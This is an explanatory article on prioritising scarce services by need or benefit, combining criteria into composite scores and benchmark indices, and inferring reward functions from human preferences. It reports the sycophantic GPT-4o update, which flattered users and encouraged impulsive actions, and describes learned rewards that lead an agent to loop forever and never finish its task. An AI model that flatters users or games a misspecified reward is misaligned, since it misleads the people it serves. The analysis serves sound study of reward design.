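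No record can contain both outcomes for one person, since Ella either takes the course or doesn't. Researchers therefore compare groups. If they decide by lottery who gets help, the average effect for people with characteristics x is

τ(x) = E[Y | helped, x] − E[Y | not helped, x].

A need score requires only the second term, which an agency can often estimate from old records before the programme exists.

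### When the rankings agree

If help removes a danger completely, a person's benefit equals their original risk, so the two scores give the same ranking. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) suggest that cash to prevent homelessness could come close to this, if the payments are effective enough. The rankings also agree if help cuts everyone's risk by the same proportion. A course that removed a quarter of the risk would take Ella from 80% to 60% and Farid from 40% to 30%, so she would gain more. If the course lowered everyone's risk by the same number of points, everyone would benefit equally, and the agency would lose nothing by ranking by need.

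The scores for need and benefit conflict when the people at greatest risk respond least to help. This can happen even if help multiplies everyone's odds of success by the same factor. If that factor is 1.3, someone with a 5% chance of success gains 1.4 percentage points, someone at 50% gains 6.5, and someone at 90% gains 2.1. Helping those with the lowest chances first therefore produces the most additional successes among people who are likely to succeed anyway, but the fewest among people who are likely to fail.

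Risk and benefit can also agree only partly. Liu, Raji and colleagues examined data from Cook County, Illinois, on supervised release, which lets defendants await trial outside jail under conditions. Supervision tended to prevent more missed court dates among higher-risk defendants, but the size of the effect differed considerably by race. Risk was therefore a better guide to benefit within a racial group than across the whole population.

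### Reminders for student aid

American students must renew their applications for federal financial aid every year. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) analysed an experiment with more than 53,000 community-college students in New York. Students chosen at random got extra texts and emails urging them to apply by a priority deadline, while the others got only the college's usual emails. The reminders raised the share who applied in time from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

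The researchers then calculated what would have happened in 2017 if only half the students had received reminders. They used models trained on other students' data to rank the students, and used the random assignment to estimate the result of each ranking. The table gives each policy's share of the gain from reminding everyone.

| Half of students who get reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
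| Least likely to apply without one | Under a third |
| Chosen at random | Half |
| Most likely to apply without one | Over two-thirds |
| Largest effect, estimated directly | 68% |
| Largest effect, estimated from the chance of applying | About 75% |

Ranking students by need did worse than a lottery. The reminders had more than twice as much effect on the half who were already more likely to apply, probably because a text message can prompt someone who is nearly ready but does little for someone who is not. Many of the students who responded least had dropped out during the year. The best policy put students with a middling chance of applying first and those with the lowest chance last.

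These figures count every timely application equally. The deadline was not binding, so a student who would otherwise have applied a few weeks late counts as much as one who would have lost a year's aid. If students with low chances were more likely to lose a year's aid without a reminder, the table understates the benefit of reminding them.

### Cash transfers in Kenya

Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022) made a similar comparison with much larger sums in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*. The charity GiveDirectly, which Niehaus co-founded, gave about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof in randomly chosen villages in western Kenya. This was three-quarters of what an average household spent in a year. The researchers used data on 4,749 eligible households, surveyed between 9 and 31 months after the transfers were due to start.

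They used 16 facts recorded beforehand, such as household size and livestock, to predict how each household would fare without the money and how much difference the money would make. They then compared the half of households predicted to be most deprived with the half predicted to gain most. The table shows levels per person and gains per household, each as a percentage of the average for all eligible households.

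| Outcome | Level without transfer, most deprived half | Level without transfer, highest-gain half | Gain, most deprived half | Gain, highest-gain half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 69% | 125% | 80% | 131% |
| Assets | 25% | 158% | 85% | 103% |
| Income | 57% | 109% | 93% | 111% |

When the outcome was consumption, only 26% of the most deprived half were also in the half with the highest gains. Two halves drawn at random would overlap by about 50%. Targeting by benefit instead of need would therefore send about three-quarters of the transfers to different households. For income, the overlap was 45%, so just over half of the transfers would go to different households.

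The evidence that households gained different amounts is strongest for consumption, but even there the researchers' preferred confidence interval for the gap just includes zero. For assets and income, their test could not rule out that every household gained the same amount.

Household size was the best predictor of both need and benefit. Larger households were better off per person and gained more in total from the same sum, perhaps because they could spare someone to start a business. The conflict therefore depends partly on how the researchers counted gains. The two halves gained equally on a food security index, which covers things like skipped meals and behaves like a per-person measure, but the highest-gain half gained about twice as much in total food consumption. Haushofer and colleagues prefer totals because a transfer costs the same however many people share it.

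### Opposite uses of one prediction

An agency that has predicted need must still decide how to use the prediction. Employment services in several countries estimate each newly unemployed person's risk of staying out of work for a long time. Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, use "doves" for officials who would give training to the people at highest risk, and "hawks" for officials who would deny them training because they consider them hopeless cases. The employment service in Flanders uses its scores to contact high-risk people first. Austria's employment service planned to concentrate support on people with middling prospects and offer little to those with very good or very bad ones.

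An error in the score has opposite effects under these policies. Someone the model wrongly rates as high-risk moves up the Flemish list but loses support under the Austrian plan. Measuring the model's accuracy cannot show which policy is better.

Zezulka and Genin simulated both policies on 32,148 unemployed people, using Swiss records from 2003. Before any change, 43.6% of the women and 39.7% of the men became long-term unemployed. They estimated how each of six programmes affected each person, then filled places in the order each policy implied. The table shows the results when everyone was sent to the best programme that still had room.

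| Policy and number of places | Long-term unemployment | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Flemish, actual places | 38.6% | 3.2 points |
| Austrian, actual places | 38.6% | 3.4 points |
| Flemish, five times as many | 34.6% | 0.9 points |
| Austrian, five times as many | 34.6% | 1.2 points |

The two priority rules produced the same total, which does not support the hawks' claim to efficiency. However, the rules helped somewhat different people. The Flemish rule did more to close the gender gap among married people without Swiss citizenship, who tended to have the worst prospects, while the Austrian rule did slightly better for groups with good prospects.

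Choosing the right programme for each person mattered more than choosing who got a place first. With the actual number of places, sending people to the programme that would help them most reduced long-term unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points compared with assigning programmes at random. The reduction was about 3.7 points with five times as many places. Vocational and computer courses lowered the risk of long-term unemployment by about 11 points on average, while job-search programmes raised it by about three. These estimates assume that the records contain everything that influenced both a caseworker's choice and a person's prospects, and that courses would work equally well after a large expansion.

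In the United States, states require unemployment claimants with high risk scores to attend re-employment services. In an evaluation reviewed by Liu, Raji and colleagues, the economist Dan Black and others (2003) improved the risk predictions but found that predicted time on benefits was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. A better forecast of need would therefore not have made the programme more effective.

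### The worst off or the greatest total gain

One can argue for helping Ella first because she is worse off, even if the course does less for her. If people are ranked by benefit, she may be passed over every year, since whatever makes her hard to help may persist. In Kenya, households headed by widows and those with few working-age adults gained less from the transfers. Haushofer and colleagues warn that sending money where it has the most effect could deepen such inequalities.

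The argument for giving Farid the place is that he is also in danger and would benefit far more from it. If an agency trains 100 people like Ella instead of 100 like him, 13 more people end up in long-term unemployment. Another kind of help might also suit Ella better. Haushofer and colleagues suggest that the most deprived households may need larger or longer support, or the removal of whatever stops them from benefiting. An agency that runs several programmes could then allocate one by benefit and another by need.

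Economists often look for a compromise by giving extra weight to gains that go to poorer people. Haushofer and colleagues valued a person's outcome y as

W(y) = (1 − e^(−αy))/α.

As α approaches zero, only the total gain counts. A higher α gives more weight to the poor. The same formula describes dislike of risk, so α can also be expressed as the value of a gamble. A 50% chance of $100 is worth $50 when α is zero, and less as α rises. By their calculation, an official choosing between the two halves should prefer the highest-gain half unless α is so high that the gamble is worth only about $36 to $38. A laboratory study in Nairobi found an average α at which the gamble is worth about $49. In the published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that ranking by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the official's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

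A rough check using the group averages gives a closer result. It relies on a common assumption in economics, that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Dividing each half's average gain in consumption by its average consumption puts the most deprived half ahead by about 10%. This does not refute the researchers' conclusion, because their household-by-household calculation includes very poor households with large gains, which can't be seen in the averages. But it does suggest that the conclusion depends heavily on predictions for individual households.

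*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion to Haushofer and colleagues. In its comparisons, ranking by effect gave better results than ranking by risk unless policymakers had extremely strong preferences for helping high-risk people regardless of benefit. This conclusion depends on the assumption that only outcomes matter. Someone who thinks justice requires putting the worst off first can accept all of these results and still choose Ella. Liu, Raji and colleagues accept that there can be good moral reasons to rank by need, but want agencies to state those reasons openly instead of assuming that the ranking is also efficient.

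### The difficulty of estimating effects

The main practical objection to benefit scores is that effects are much harder to estimate than risks. An agency can check a risk score against what happened to each person, but it can never observe how much an intervention changed one person's outcome. To estimate effects, it needs an experiment or strong assumptions, and an experiment large enough to measure the average effect may be too small to show who gains most. In the student data, the real differences in effect were only about 55% to 80% as large as the estimated ones.

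The choice of method can also mislead. When Haushofer and colleagues used ordinary regression to choose which households to help, it predicted consumption gains more than twice as large as the actual gains. The households it chose gained 20% less than those chosen by a method designed to estimate effects.

A ranking can still be useful when the estimates behind it are poor. The direct estimates in the student experiment were noisy, yet they captured 68% of the gain. Athey and colleagues did better by combining the two approaches. They first predicted each student's chance of applying without a reminder, which is fairly easy, and then assumed that reminders multiply everyone's odds by the same factor, so the experiment only had to estimate that factor. This shortcut works badly if effects vary in ways unrelated to need. In simulations with much more variation, the direct estimates did better,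 and a model that used both kinds of information came close to the better method in each case.

Agencies without an experiment might guess who will respond. Ranking students from the highest chance of applying to the lowest would have worked well, but before the experiment the reverse order looked just as reasonable. Zezulka and Genin recommend that agencies allocate some places at random to learn the effects while the programme runs.

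Even good estimates help only if staff use them. Liu, Raji and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly selected caseworkers saw which employment programme was likely to help each client most. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations.

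## Combining several criteria into one score

An agency that cares about both need and benefit, or about several kinds of harm, still has to put people in a single order. It usually does so with a composite score. The designers choose the criteria, rescale each one so that the numbers are comparable, multiply each by a weight, and add the results. For K criteria, a person's score is

α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + α_K y_K,

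where each y is a rescaled prediction and the weights α add up to 1. Using a single label is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are zero.

### Rescaling can reverse a ranking

If criteria are combined without rescaling, their units determine the result. A hospital that adds predicted cost in dollars to the predicted chance of a return visit is effectively ranking patients by cost. To avoid this, each criterion can be expressed in standard deviations above or below the average, or as a percentile. Watson-Daniels and colleagues mention both methods and note that the choice affects the results.

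In this invented example, predicted cost averages $10,000 with a standard deviation of $20,000, because a few patients are extremely expensive. The chance of a return visit averages 20%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

| | Patient G | Patient H |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | $90,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance of a return visit | 15% | 35% |
| Cost in standard deviations | +4.0 | +0.5 |
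| Return visit in standard deviations | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| **Average, equal weights** | **1.75** | **1.0** |
| Cost percentile | 99 | 88 |
| Return visit percentile | 31 | 93 |
| **Average, equal weights** | **65** | **90.5** |

Scaling the criteria by standard deviations puts G first and converting them to percentiles puts H first, though neither method is a mistake. Standard deviations preserve the distances between values, so one extreme value can outweigh everything else. Percentiles discard those distances, so raising G's cost from $90,000 to $900,000 would add almost nothing to its score.

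Rescaling matters because a criterion's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its spread. If all patients have nearly the same chance of a return visit, that criterion barely affects the ranking, even with a large weight.

For linear regression, Watson-Daniels and colleagues prove that training one model on a weighted sum of the outcomes gives the same scores as training a separate model on each outcome and adding the predictions with the same weights. The proof does not cover methods such as random forests, and rescaling the separate predictions before adding them changes the weights.

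### Sums, minimums and products

If the scores for each criterion are added, a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. Multiplying the scores allows this only partly, and taking the minimum doesn't allow it at all, because each case is scored by its worst criterion.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Safety | Average | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
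| Answer 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.6 |
| Answer 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.5 |

Each rule picks a different winner. The product has one technical advantage: doubling the scale of a criterion doubles every answer's product, so the order stays the same. With a sum or a minimum, changing the scale of one criterion can change the order.

Published tests of AI models use these rules too. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, runs AutomationBench-AA, a test of 657 business tasks. A model scores zero on a task if it breaks any of the task's guardrails, such as a ban on altering a certain record. Otherwise its score is the share of objectives it completed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads on this measure with 68.5%, and the company lists Grok 4.6 (66.7%) and GLM-5.3 (62.2%) behind it. The company also reports how often a model completes every objective without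 breaking a guardrail. Astra also leads on this measure, with 41.6%, but the models listed behind it are Claude Fable 5.1 (32.1%) and Claude Opus 5 (28.3%).

### Housing in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which runs the child-welfare tool, also uses a composite score to decide which homeless people get long-term housing. In 2019, about 800 places became free, and the county assessed more than 2,000 eligible households. It launched the Allegheny Housing Assessment in August 2020. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Using Predictive Risk Modeling to Prioritize Services for People Experiencing Homelessness* (2020), the original tool combined three models that separately predicted whether, in the next 12 months, a person would be hospitalized for mental illness, be booked into jail, or visit an emergency room at least four times.

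The designers considered predicting whether a person would have at least one of these events. They rejected the idea because it would have favoured people at risk of the most common event, emergency visits. They also dropped a fourth outcome, contact with substance-use services, partly because seeking treatment can be a good sign.

To combine the models, the designers converted each score, which runs up to 20, into points. A score of 20 earns five points, 18–19 earns four, 15–17 earns three, 10–14 earns two and 5–9 earns one. The tool adds the points and sorts people into ten groups of equal size. Converting scores to points is another form of rescaling, and it can reverse the order of two people. Suppose Iris scores 20, 9 and 9 on the three models, and Joel scores 14 on each. Joel's raw total is higher, 42 to 38, but Iris gets seven points and he gets six.

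#### Adding homelessness as a criterion

The original score did not include the risk of further homelessness. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) describes an update that added a model to predict any shelter stay or contact with street outreach within a year. This outcome now has half the weight, and the other three have a sixth each. The county cites evidence that its housing programmes effectively eliminate the risk of future homelessness. If so, ranking people by this risk also ranks them by how much they would benefit.

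The table shows how often people with the highest scores, 8 to 10, had each outcome.

| Outcome | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Any homelessness | 41% | 56% |
| Four or more emergency visits | 34% | 34% |
| Jail booking | 28% | 28% |
| Mental-health hospital stay | 15% | 17% |
| Death from any cause | 4.5% | 4.4% |

The three original outcomes lost half their combined weight, yet the new score identifies people at risk of them about as well as before. The weights may not fully explain this result, because the county also nearly doubled its training data and changed the training method. Better predictions could have offset the lower weights.

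The change did affect who would get housing. Staff are most likely to house single people who score 10 and families who score at least 7. Women's share of these single people fell from 30% to 23%, and their share of these families fell from 83% to 71%. This is probably because 38% of men in the data became homeless within a year, compared with 26% of women. Racial shares changed by at most three percentage points.

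The county concluded that the update does not substantially shift the allocation of resources. That is fair for the racial figures but odd for the gender figures. If the number of family places stays the same, a 12-point drop means at least 12% of them go to different families.

The new weight could make a difference because the homelessness model measures something largely separate from the other three outcomes. When the county used it to rank people by their risk of those outcomes, its accuracy was only 0.55 to 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. The mental-health model reached 0.70 for frequent emergency visits.

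### Mixing rewards for a language model

Developers who train a language model on several reward signals face the same steps. If the grading model marks each criterion in a rubric as met (1) or not met (0), the reward can be the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_K c_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K).

Suppose a rubric for medical advice has four items: naming the likely cause, saying when to seek emergency care, using plain language and staying under 200 words. One answer meets only the first two items. Another meets all except the advice on emergency care. With equal weights, the second answer scores higher, 3/4 to 2/4. If each of the two medical items counts three times as much as each of the others, the first answer scores higher, 6/8 to 5/8.

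How a developer divides the rubric into items also affects how much each criterion counts. Splitting "plain language" into separate items for short sentences, common words and clear layout triples its influence if every item counts equally. Similarly, two of the housing tool's three original outcomes concerned health, so equal weights gave health two-thirds of the score.

#### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

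On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

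OpenAI's fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the company trains its models on several reward signals and that their relative weighting shapes the resulting behaviour. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

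An invented example shows how an added signal can do this. Suppose the primary reward scores a frank answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer one point higher. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary reward keeps a weight of 1, the frank answer leads by 0.5 − w. Under the usual RLHF objective, with penalty β, the ideal policy multiplies the starting odds of the frank answer over the flattering one by

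exp((0.5 − w)/β).

If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the policy gives the frank answer 73% of the time when w is 0.4 and 27% of the time when w is 0.6. If β is 0.02, the same change in w reduces the frank answer's share from 99% to 1%. Behaviour changes more abruptly around w = 0.5 when the penalty is weaker.

OpenAI published no weights, so nobody outside the company can say how closely this example matches the real case. The company called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. Automated evaluations of the finished model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy at that stage and released the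 update.

### Benchmarks that combine many tests

Benchmarks also combine results, and their ranking of two models can depend on a third that ought to be irrelevant. Suppose model A beats model B on three tests out of five, and an evaluator ranks models by their average position. A leads with 1.4 to B's 1.6. The evaluator then adds a weak model, C, which comes last on the three tests that A wins and lands between B and A on the other two. A's average position is now 1.8 and B's is still 1.6, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed.

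In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt examined seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the model rankings differed from task to task, the more a benchmark's overall ranking shifted in response to trivial changes. This is awkward for designers, who usually add varied tasks to make a benchmark more informative.

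#### Accuracy, hallucination and a combined score

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a factual test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that shows how much the choice of measure matters among current models. Artificial Analysis reports three results for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer. The combined score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

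The table gives the leaders at three times in 2026. The spring results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* and the September results from Artificial Analysis. The latest results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a revised test that leaves out the questions that had become too easy.

| | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate | Highest combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
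| Spring | GPT-5.5, 57% | Grok 4.20, 17% | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 33 |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 |
| Late 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, 79% | Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Claude Fable 5.2, 67 |

In spring and September, each measure had a different leader. In the latest results, the first three places are the same for accuracy and the combined score, and Claude Fable 5.2 holds all three at different effort settings. Only the hallucination rate gives a different result, and it is of little use alone because a model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%.

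The combined score subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones, and this equal weighting is a choice. Claude Fable 5.2's results imply about 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones per 100 questions, for a score of 67. A hypothetical rival with 64 right, 1 wrong and 35 declined would score 63. If each wrong answer subtracted two points instead of one, the rival would lead by 62 to 55. The order changes once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 1.4 points.

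Artificial Analysis combines the same results differently in its broader Intelligence Index. The company says accuracy has a weight of 10% there and avoiding hallucination (100% minus the hallucination rate) has a weight of 5%. The invented rival would earn about 11.3 of the 15 available points and Claude Fable 5.2 about 10.0, so the company's two formulas would rank these two models in opposite orders.

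#### Changing the tests in an index

The Intelligence Index also shows how changing two tests can affect a close ranking. On 4 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2, with Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second. Version 4.3 replaced one test and upgraded another to a harder edition. The two tests made up 15% of the index, and the weights of its four categories did not change. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that the two models were tied at 53 by 9 September. Astra's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, grew from four points to six.

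A different revision the month before had little effect on scores. When Artificial Analysis switched to a more capable model for grading answers, most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest change was a gain of 2.7 points. The same models stayed at the top.

Rescaling affects this index as well. One of its tests, AA-Briefcase, produces Elo ratings, which are calculated from pairwise contests, as in chess. In version 5.0.1 the company subtracts 500 from a rating and divides by 2,000, then gives the result a weight of 15%. A lead of 100 Elo points is therefore worth 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead would have doubled that, even with the same stated weight.

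### The case for equal weights

Since any set of weights is open to dispute, designers often weight every criterion equally. Equal weights are easy to explain and leave less room to adjust the weights until a favoured candidate wins. They also often produce overall scores similar to those from unequal weights. Suppose three criteria have equal spreads and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. The overall scores from equal weights and from weights of 60%, 20% and 20% then have a correlation of 0.96. If the three criteria are uncorrelated, this falls to 0.87.

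The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known empirical case for equal weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He compared them with weights fitted to past data by regression and then tested on new cases. When predicting how professors would later rate graduate students, equal weights had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual ratings, compared with 0.38 for the fitted weights. Regression can fit chance patterns in a small sample, a problem equal weights avoid. But for distinguishing psychosis from neurosis, where far more cases were available, the fitted weights did better, with a correlation of 0.46 compared with 0.34.

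*Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026) found in one machine-learning experiment that even the method of combination can be unimportant. Its system chooses which examples people should label next, using two measures of what the current model has yet to learn. A weighted sum, a sum of ranks, a sum of values expressed in standard deviations and a product all gave results between 0.723 and 0.731, a difference too small to distinguish from chance over three runs. Both measures came from the same set of predictions and ran from 0 to 1, which limited how much they could conflict. The paper warns against sums of unlike quantities, where one extreme value can dominate.

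These findings support equal weights less strongly when a score decides who gets a scarce resource. At a correlation of 0.96, about a fifth of the top 10% would still change, and at 0.87 about a third would. Watson-Daniels and colleagues use the term "multi-target ambiguity" for the share of cases whose selection depends on the weights. Dawes could also check his weights against a later outcome, such as the professors' ratings. Allegheny County can check how well its score predicts jail or homelessness, but it has no record of overall harm from which to work out how much each should count.

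## Inferring a reward from human choices

Designers can set weights by hand when a score has three or four criteria. But nobody can list everything that makes an answer helpful or a car's driving sensible, so developers often infer a reward function from people's choices. The inferred reward depends on the question developers ask and on how they assume people's choices relate to what those people want.

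### Ratings and rankings of the same answers

A developer can ask people to score each answer separately or to pick the better of two. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgment on the same answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. To compare the ratings, which ran from 1 to 7, with the choices, they counted the higher-rated answer as the preferred one and equal ratings as a tie. The table covers 500 human-judged pairs of answers, and each figure is a share of all pairs.

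| | Ranked equal | A ranked better | B ranked better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| A rated higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| B rated higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Ratings and rankings disagree on 59% of pairs. In about three-quarters of these disagreements, one method gives a tie and the other a winner. They pick opposite winners on 14% of all pairs, which is about a third of the pairs where both give a winner. When GPT-3.5-Turbo judged 42,000 pairs, its ratings and rankings disagreed on 58% of them and picked opposite winners on 9%.

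Some of this disagreement would probably have arisen even with a single method. Bansal and colleagues also compared one person's rankings with the majority view of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. The ratings and rankings in the table agree 63% of the time when scored the same way. Switching between ratings and rankings therefore seems to have changed the label about as often as switching people did.

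The pairs with conflicting results tended to be closer in quality, so small differences in what people paid attention to could decide the outcome. In one example, people who compared two answers chose the denser one and found the other dull, but people who rated the answers one at a time marked the denser one down, partly because it seemed not to follow the instructions.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings. The model trained on rankings could not learn from ties, which made up 47% of them. They used each reward model to choose the best of 64 Alpaca-7B answers to each of 553 new instructions, and people compared the chosen answers with those of an older OpenAI model. When people judged by ranking, Alpaca-7B won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the one trained on ratings and 45.1% with the one trained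 on rankings. When people judged by rating instead, the reward model trained on ratings raised the win rate by 5 points and the one trained on rankings raised it by 4.3.

The six-point lead of the reward model trained on rankings disappeared when people judged the results by giving ratings. The other model then came out 0.7 points ahead, but with 553 instructions, a gap that small could easily be chance. A developer who uses rankings for both training and testing would see the six-point lead and might conclude that rankings are better.

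### What annotators think they are doing

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares annotators to survey respondents. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later, which suggested that they had no settled opinion. The paper argues that some annotators' choices also reflect no settled opinion, especially when the answers concern values or the request is open-ended. It accepts that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

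Instructions can also change the labels. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, describe earlier studies in which people changed their judgments when they believed a system would learn from them, with some overriding their own view to teach it a norm. They also cite research that found annotators have a lot of discretion in applying principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and use that discretion differently. The specification therefore includes what annotators are told about the purpose of their answers and whether the principles are defined for them.

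### Reward models trained for the same purpose

Developers who don't want to collect their own comparisons can download a reward model. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared ten of them, nine from the top twenty on a public leaderboard. They gave each model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every possible answer of a single token (a word or part of a word), about 128,000 answers for some models and 256,000 for others.

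The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer. One small model gave some of its highest scores to "love", "wonder" and "hope". Its lowest-scoring answers were mostly slurs and words for violence, but they also included "pathologist". Common words tended to score too highly across the models. References to some groups of people, such as "homosexuals" and "Black people", systematically scored low, perhaps because of training meant to prevent harmful answers.

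The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. With the original question, scores varied more among positive words than among negative ones, and a negative version of the question reversed the pattern.

One-word answers are unlike most of these models' training data, so the models may score ordinary answers more similarly. Christian and colleagues also found large differences on longer sequences, but they had searched for sequences with extreme scores. The models also differ in size and in the language model each developer started from, which makes it hard to say what caused the differences. Still, RLHF pushes a chatbot towards extreme scores, so two reward models that score typical answers similarly could train it to behave differently.

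### The reward in a clip or the quality of the decisions

In robotics and games, people often compare two short clips of behaviour. Developers usually assume that people tend to prefer the clip with the larger total reward, which researchers call the partial return. This is the Bradley–Terry model with each clip's total as its score. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people look instead at how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. They call this shortfall regret. If every action has a predictable result, a clip's regret is

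V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end)),

where V is the most reward anyone could collect from that point onwards. The Bradley–Terry formula still gives the probabilities, but each clip's score is now minus its regret.

Suppose a delivery van is five moves from its destination. Each move costs $1, arriving pays $50, and the van can collect each $1 coin once. In clip A, the van makes three moves away from the destination and collects a coin on each. In clip B, it makes three moves towards the destination and collects nothing.

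| | Clip A | Clip B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the clip | $0 | −$3 |
| Most it could earn from the start | $45 | $45 |
| Most it could earn from the end | $42 | $48 |
| Regret | $3 | $0 |
| **Chance of being preferred, judging by reward** | **95%** | **5%** |
| **Chance of being preferred, judging by regret** | **5%** | **95%** |

The two assumptions predict opposite choices, so they lead a developer to infer different rewards from the same choice. If a person picks B, a developer who assumes regret can conclude that the destination is worth reaching. A developer who assumes partial return has to conclude that the moves in B were more rewarding in themselves, and might infer that coins are bad.

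Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips, one of a car speeding towards a brick wall and one of a car that scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. The first clip contains more reward if it ends just before the impact, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

#### What people did

To test the two assumptions, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people a delivery game with known rewards and collected 1,812 comparisons between clips. Regret predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to assigning probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% to the choices people made, so neither assumption predicted individual choices well.

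Both assumptions always led to near-optimal driving with about 180 comparisons or more, but with roughly 20 to 90, the regret assumption did so more often than the partial-return one. However, the researchers had collected some of the comparisons only to help the partial-return version. Without those comparisons, it did worse than a van moving at random.

Partial return has another weakness when tasks can end at different times. For example, a robot might lose one point per step until it reaches a goal. If its reward is learned from comparisons between equally long clips, the learned reward could be two points too high on every step, and the comparisons would not show the error because it raises both clips' totals equally. The robot would then earn one point per step, and its best policy would be never to reach the goal. Adding a constant is harmless when a reward model scores one complete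 answer, because every answer gets it once.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by partial return. The developer then fits a function that gives the best move a score of zero and any worse move a negative score, and treats this function as the reward. In the van example, this mistake alone is harmless because maximising the total score still takes the van to its destination. But if training also happens to add more than a dollar to every move's score, the van can earn more by driving back and forth forever.

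For ordinary chatbots, the choice between these two assumptions mostly doesn't matter. Both give the same probabilities when two clips have the same starting point, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, as two complete answers to one prompt do. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect the distinction to matter more when language models carry out longer tasks and people compare parts of those tasks.

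### Teaching people to match the assumption

A developer can also keep the assumption and change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this in the delivery game by displaying each clip's total reward or regret on the screen, and people's choices shifted clearly towards the measure they saw. Developers can't do this in practice, because calculating either measure requires already knowing the reward function. Training people to judge by one of the two measures also worked, with ten people in each group.

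Changing only the question had a smaller effect. The researchers asked one group which path had better immediate outcomes and another which path reflected better decision-making, instead of asking "Which path do you prefer?" The first wording moved choices slightly towards partial return, and the second moved them towards regret by an amount that could have been due to chance. Each group had nine people, too few to measure the effect of wording precisely.

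A further experiment added tunnels that sent the van to a random place. The researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would take account of where the van ended up, including any luck involved. Instead, people moved significantly towards judging the quality of the decisions.

Choices that fit the assumption better did not always produce a better reward function. People trained to judge by partial return did so far more consistently, yet the rewards learned from their choices led to comparatively poor driving. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of identifying a reward from partial returns. When they trained people in one game and tested them in another, the training in partial return carried over but the training in regret did not, perhaps because calculating regret had tired people out. Even so, the untrained group's choices already matched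 regret more closely than the choices of people trained in partial return matched partial return.

### How large an error a wrong model of people can cause

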